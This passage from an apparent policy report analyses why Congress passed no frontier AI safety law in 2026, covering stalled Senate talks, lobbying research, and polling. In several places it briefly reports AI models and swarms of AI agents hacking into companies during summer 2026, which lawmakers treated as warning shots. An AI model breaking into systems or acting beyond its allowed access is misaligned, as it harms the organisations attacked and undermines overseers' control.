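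Republicans were not united behind Trump. Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" and suggested that the industry first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could write some of the results into law and penalise companies that broke them. On 23 September Thune told Axios that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune may have known Trump's position from private conversations, but he was also trying to save his own bill.

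### Attempts to go around the committees

In requesting unanimous consent on 16 September, Senator John Kennedy was partly admitting that the normal route was closed. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports him saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He thought his own kill-switch bill was the only idea that could pass quickly.

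Rand Paul's objection ended the attempt that evening. Besides worrying about search engines and medical software, Paul objected to the procedure. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he said the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy", and that senators should first hear from people who work in it. This is a fair criticism of using unanimous consent to pass a new regulatory duty, but it applies less to Congress's position in general, since senators had been hearing from AI executives since 2023. Kennedy blamed his own party more than he blamed Paul, telling Fox News, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say."

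In mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their testing bill. They said that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender). The letter could not force a vote, and the leaders did not schedule one.

At the end of September, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). So the Senate still had time for bills that nobody opposed.

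On 30 September, Cruz used the same power against a bill on present harms, objecting to Marsha Blackburn's proposal to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). In those weeks, one senator's objection was enough to stop an AI bill, whether it addressed present harms or catastrophic risk.

### The standstill of 29 September

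By late September the Senate was also about to leave. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that their talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and still wanted to move forward, but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". His committee had a Republican majority, so he could probably have got a bill through markup without Democrats, but it would then have failed on the Senate floor, where it needed sixty votes. In June, he had said that his planned AI markup was for bills with "a real chance of passing into law" (IAPP, *Congressional stalemates take wind out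 of US digital policy sails*).

The same day, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described a White House meeting between Trump, Johnson and AI executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation.

The table shows where each proposal stopped.

| Step | Proposal | Who stopped it | Reason given |
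|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a text | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | The negotiators themselves | Disagreement over how far to go |
| Senate markup | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Cruz | No agreement between the parties |
| Senate vote | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Senate leaders, who scheduled none | No specific reason reported |
| Unanimous consent | Kennedy's bill | Paul | Too broad, and no hearings |
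| House vote | FRONTIER Act and Lieu–Moran bill | Johnson | Innovation, China and self-regulation |
| President's signature | None got this far | – | Trump saw no need for a new law |

John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, attributed the lack of Senate votes to the short time left and other priorities, and said he saw no AI solution ready for a vote. The calendar was a real limit, but the leaders had some control over it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson put a bill on data centre costs on the floor that week, but nothing on frontier safety.

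Trump never had to veto a bill, but his opposition probably mattered well before that stage. IAPP had reported in the summer that Cruz would probably want the administration's approval before taking a broad AI package to his committee. In September, a Republican senator would have had to vote for guardrails against a danger that the president had just called a hoax, with little chance that they would become law.

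Democrats had their own reason to wait. Many already spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber and could ask for stricter terms. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress". At the start of October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Companies that wanted broad preemption therefore had a reason to settle early, but Democrats had less reason to offer preemption.

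### A comparison with the 2022 gun law

Solender points out that Congress is most likely to cooperate across party lines after a crisis, and gives the 2022 gun safety law as one example. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A small group of senators from both parties began to negotiate and published their text four weeks later. President Biden signed it on 25 June, thirty-two days after the shooting.

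Those senators did not start with an agreed text either, so the lack of one can't fully explain why the September 2026 warnings produced no law. But the leaders of both parties in the Senate encouraged their talks, and the president wanted to sign a bill. Much of their law also adjusted or funded existing measures, such as background checks and mental health programmes, whereas the AI negotiators had to design a new legal duty and decide who could enforce it. The AI negotiators also had less time, because the House was due to leave less than two weeks after Coxon's post, and the Senate about two weeks after that.

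In September 2026, no AI bill had both finished text and the support of the leaders who control the agenda. The FRONTIER Act had been public since July and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for almost a year. Their sponsors could talk about them on television, but Johnson controlled the House floor and Cruz the Senate committee. The Senate majority leader backed another proposal, but its text was not finished.

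The warnings also did little to settle the policy disagreements. Someone convinced that AI could kill everyone still had to decide whether a judge or the commerce secretary should halt a model, and whether California should keep its law. Fear might make a senator more willing to compromise on such questions, but it could also make a compromise look too weak. One month's events can't show which effect is stronger.

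The shock still led the Senate majority leader to say publicly that frontier models need guardrails, and it brought older bills back into the news within days. This gives advocates more reason to settle a bill's wording and find a powerful sponsor before the next shock, because they may have only a week or two to use it.

### Cantwell's principles and the lame-duck session

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, did not take part in the September talks, though she had given feedback earlier. In a Senate speech on 15 September she called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards". She would not accept preemption in return for a weak federal law. Her position was therefore closer to the coalition's than the reported draft was, although the coalition rejected preemption more firmly.

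In October she followed this with a set of principles for a federal AI law. Principles come even earlier in the process than an outline like the SAFE AI Act's. Senators can support independent testing without deciding who pays the tester or what happens when a model fails.

The principles gained importance in November, when Democrats won the Senate. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair in January, and would then decide which AI bills get a markup. Cruz, who remains chair until then, described the lame-duck session as the next chance for a markup, but Democrats have had little reason to hurry. By early December Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and the three senators do not appear to have published their text.

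### The dispute over a select committee

A chamber sets up a select committee to handle a particular subject, often for a limited time. Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan one on AI to House Democratic leaders before Gallego suggested it publicly. Supporters think it would give Congress a group of members and staff who know the subject. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it to avoid spending staff time learning about AI when another panel could "do that work for me".

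Some members privately objected that the new panel would clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. The objection is partly about status, but it also matters for legislation. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and a third with a claim on the subject could either build support for a bill or stall it. Most of Solender's sources still thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance.

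Kennedy complained that Paul's proposed study committee would only cause delay. The same could be true of the select committee if House members treat it as a reason to wait for its report.

Hakeem Jeffries had not decided in September whether to create the committee, and as speaker-designate he will now have the main say. The most important detail will be whether it can write and amend bills. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up a select committee on climate change over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. The select committee could hold hearings but not advance legislation. The climate bill that the House passed two years later went through Energy and Commerce and died in the Senate.

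## How to tell whether advocacy changed the legislation

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, but advocates may still have affected what it did. An advocacy group can get members to take up a subject, change a bill's text, help block a bill, or help get one enacted. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a group may have had one without having another.

| Kind of influence | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
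|---|---|---|
| Putting a subject on the agenda | Members the group briefed take it up more often than similar members it did not brief | A member mentions the subject after a meeting |
| Shaping a bill's text | Successive drafts, and a dated memo asking for a change that few others wanted | The group likes the final wording |
| Blocking a bill | A member whose decision was crucial gives a reason that came from the group | The group opposed a bill that failed |
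| Getting a bill enacted | Sponsors and opponents agree that it would have failed without the group | The group endorsed a bill that passed |

Most claims of influence rely on the fact that a group campaigned before something happened. ControlAI, for example, had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. Congress has 535 voting members. If ControlAI had picked those offices at random, and thirty members later sponsored AI safety bills for unrelated reasons, it would still have briefed about five of them by chance. The overlap would probably be larger in practice, because advocates ask to see members who already seem interested.

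A group could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which congressional offices to brief first, then comparing their members with those not yet briefed. The comparison would be imperfect because members talk to one another and few sponsor AI bills, but it might show whether briefings lead to more questions at hearings or more signatures on letters. No catastrophic-risk group appears to have published a test like this.

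Hearing transcripts can also help. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) coded 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, looking for industry's influence in the assumptions that speakers shared. A similar study could trace arguments about loss of control from the advocates' papers to senators' questions.

Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 participants in Swiss energy policy and compared three measures of influence: whether participants got what they wanted, how influential they thought they were, and how influential others thought they were. The results differed substantially between measures. Money predicted influence on all three, but not always in the same direction. So a group's own account of its success, or its reputation in Washington, is a poor substitute for comparing its requests with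 the bill.

The best-documented case of advocacy changing a bill's text is the narrower preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, although several groups had criticized the earlier clause, so it is hard to credit any one of them. For blocking legislation, the best-documented case is LawAI's analysis before the 99–1 vote, because its argument matched the reason Senator Blackburn gave for abandoning the deal.

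### What lobbying research would predict

Most attempts to change federal policy fail, whoever makes them. In the standard study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled lobbying organisations, giving more weight to active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This avoided the common mistake of studying only well-known disputes, and produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

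Policy did not change on almost seven in ten of the issues in the first two years, and after four years it still had not changed on six in ten. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. The richer side did not reliably win, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to Chicago Reference's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*.

One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, while challengers got some change on five of the twelve where they had it.

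The president's administration mattered more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated each side's chance of success within two years, holding other factors at typical values:

| Side | Administration's position | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Not pushing for change | 88% |
| Defending existing policy | Pushing for change | 29% |
| Seeking change | Not defending existing policy | 24% |
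| Seeking change | Defending existing policy | 6% |

In November 2025 the advocates were defending the states' power to regulate AI against a president who wanted to override it. That corresponds to the 29% row, so keeping preemption out of the defence bill was a real achievement, but it is unclear how much credit the advocates deserve. Governors, attorneys general and members of the defence committees were on the same side, and the study found that allies in government help. In September 2026 the advocates wanted a new law, and the president was calling the danger a hoax. That is close to the 6% row, where even a very good campaign would usually fail.

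These percentages are rough because they rest on only twelve issues where the administration pushed for change and eighteen where it defended existing policy. The data also predate super PACs. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, returns to the same 98 issues to examine whether the findings still hold.

Money is only weakly linked to victory, but the Cato Institute's review of the book notes that it does let groups take part in lobbying. An article on the political science site Good Authority adds that business can pursue many issues at once, while citizen groups have to concentrate on the biggest and most contentious ones. AI lobbying fits this description. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the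 100 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists, according to Sludge (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025.

Research found that on sixteen issues where business faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and the coalitions won seven. Against labour, business won nine of eleven. These results support a milder view than that of Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, who wrote that he doubted Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek.

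AI bills rarely become law, which also makes the lack of a catastrophic-risk law less surprising. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that 558 of the 82,967 bills in Congress since 2015 had AI-related titles, and that 14 of those 558 (2.5%) became law. If each of the eight catastrophic-risk entries in Steptoe's tracker had the same chance, there would be a roughly 80% probability that none became law. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, which included a study with 24 experts in early 2025, concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

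The campaign is also young. Most catastrophic-risk groups started lobbying Congress in 2023 or later, while lobbying had lasted at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues Baumgartner studied.

### Kingdon's three streams

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why years of advocacy can seem useless and then suddenly matter. He described three streams that develop largely on their own: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as the public mood or a change of government. Sometimes all three line up in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting chance to join them.

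Kingdon built on the 1972 "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's description of organisations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". A good example is the off-switch that Stuart Russell proposed to senators in 2023, three years before hacking by AI models gave members of Congress an obvious reason to want one.

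A policy window can close because the crisis passes or because "no single alternative emerges", according to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. In September 2026, members of Congress had at least six rival proposals on frontier AI and did not unite behind any.

If Kingdon is right, it is more useful to ask whether a law's text would have existed without the advocates than what percentage of the law they caused. Suppose a bill needs both an alarming incident and a finished text. The bill fails if either is missing, so credit for its passage cannot sensibly be divided into shares that add up to 100%.

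Howlett (2016) warns that Kingdon's model is overwhelmingly about agenda-setting and that researchers cannot simply apply it to later stages of policymaking. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why members of Congress were suddenly talking about AI than why three senators failed to agree on a duty of care.

### Do the warnings persuade anyone?

Advocates could influence the agenda by persuading voters, who then press their representatives. Extinction seems a poor subject for this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about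 existential risk scored lowest overall.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. The test also predates the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have changed the ranking.

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026, in which people recorded their reactions to a script as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". The report gives no figure for this effect, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not account for all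 of it. People in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that advocates can win support for a safety law without first convincing people of the worst risks.

Wilson describes a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These answers are weak evidence of a lasting change, because people gave them immediately after reading and may have said what they thought the researcher expected.

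None of these studies tested members of Congress. The nearest evidence comes from a late 2021 study by Purdue University researchers of how state legislators respond to different messages about AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (LSE Blogs, 2024) reports that stories mattered as much as expert information. This might favour advocates who focus on present harms, because they have more victims to talk about.

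Advocates may also be lobbying people who already agree with them on some questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules instead of a single set of federal rules. Opposition to preemption on Capitol Hill may therefore owe less to lobbying than advocates think.

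### Other explanations for Congress's interest

AI incidents, company leaders' warnings, public opinion and rivalry with China could each have made Congress more interested in catastrophic risk. A fair test is to ask what members would have done if the advocacy groups had never existed.

Even without advocacy, legislators would surely have reacted to AI models breaking into companies. Their interest would have jumped in the summer of 2026, and they would have talked mostly about hacking and containment. Much of this happened. LaCasse reported that members of both parties floated proposals after the incidents. On 3 September the sponsors of the three state frontier laws called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But those sponsors had already written their laws. The Senate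 licensing framework of 2023, Romney's bill of 2024 and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025 also came before the incidents. So the incidents probably explain most of the surge of interest, but not where the proposals came from.

Company leaders would probably have warned Congress too. But if members were simply following those leaders, interest in strict rules should have faded when the leaders changed their minds. Altman turned against compulsory approval in May 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make testing compulsory four months later. Amodei kept warning, though, so this is only a partial test.

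The leaders' views are not independent of the advocates' either. In 2023 Altman said MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of the advocates' influence may therefore have reached Congress through the companies, years before any of the groups hired a lobbyist.

Public opinion needs more detail because poll answers depend so much on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers an earlier survey of 3,008 registered voters, from late May and early June.

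| What people were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too quickly in the US | 64% agree (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans) | Labow |
| Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Requiring independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
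| Which is more worrying: people using AI to harm humanity, or AI agents acting on their own | 52% people, 33% agents | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% say likely | Jain |
| The voter's two most important issues | 6% include AI | Jain |

The phrase "could potentially" is easy to agree with, which helps explain why 73% expressed concern about human survival while only 27% thought extinction likely. Almost all of that 27% left AI out of their top two issues, so few were likely to base their vote on it. Some other detailed polls deserve extra caution. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), for example, comes from a group that favours regulation and surveyed volunteers from online panels, whereas AP-NORC surveyed a random sample of the population.

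Without the advocates, public opinion would still have given Congress a reason to regulate AI, but Congress would probably have paid more attention to jobs and daily life. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported that the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

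A sudden change in the public mood does not seem to explain what happened in September either. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, 11 points more than a year earlier (Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)). After the summer's incidents and Coxon's warning, the figure was 53%. Fear of extinction may have grown even though this figure did not. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, which is closer to the negotiating groups' position than to a ban.

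Rivalry with China would have led to chip controls and measures against the theft of American models even without the advocates. It might also have led to tests for weapons-related abilities. But it gives members of Congress little reason to worry about an American company losing control of its own model, and opponents of a pause use it as their main argument. The rivalry therefore explains the progress of export controls much better than it explains the bills on audits or shutdown.

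None of the four is a good explanation for the detailed proposals on loss of control and outside audits that appeared before 2026. The advocates' contribution is most plausible here, though university scientists such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio could have made some of the same arguments without them.

### Did the advocacy backfire?

Some critics argue that the advocates made a law less likely. They say the advocates' demands for licences and heavy legal duties frightened AI companies into organising against regulation, and their ties to Democrats and liberal donors turned Republicans against AI safety. David Sacks's attacks on Anthropic and the campaign against Alex Bores both fit this view.

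Research makes it plausible that advocacy provokes opposition. Baumgartner and colleagues found that when one side of an issue had more resources, the other side tended to have more too, with a correlation of about 0.4. They take this as a sign that powerful campaigns provoke powerful opponents. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examined state AI policy between 2019 and 2022, using four cases of legislation and a survey of 129 state legislators. It found that the parties cooperated easily at first, but cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are probably the better evidence.

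However, the companies had other reasons to organise. Public Citizen found that the number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, just after ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product. States were also passing laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring, which affect far more companies than frontier laws do. Meta alone put $65 million into super PACs, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). The super PAC network Leading the Future started less than two months after the Senate rejected the state-law moratorium and may have been a response to that defeat, but timing is no better as evidence that advocacy backfired than as evidence that it succeeded. Leading the Future's backers at Andreessen Horowitz had also already helped to fund Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC it copied.

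The industry's reaction was also divided. ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that groups funded partly by AI industry leaders disagreed about how the government should oversee AI. Anthropic funded the side that wanted stricter rules.

The claim about Republicans is even weaker when applied to voters. In an AP-NORC poll, more than half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and about as many Republicans as Democrats wanted the government to make human control a priority. The hostility is mainly among some party leaders, who also oppose many other regulations. Algorithmic discrimination is a useful comparison because catastrophic-risk groups have done little to promote laws against it. The AI Civil Rights Act has no Republican lead sponsor, while the main frontier bills do. If the advocates had made catastrophic risk unusually partisan, one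 would expect the frontier bills to be the ones without Republican lead sponsors.

A narrower version of the backfire claim is more convincing. California's SB 1047 and the early licensing proposals gave companies something specific to campaign against, and may have made later, milder bills look like a first step towards such strict rules. Testing this requires knowing why donors started giving and whether they would have opposed a transparency law anyway. The donors' internal messages might show this, but the groups that hold them have little reason to publish them.
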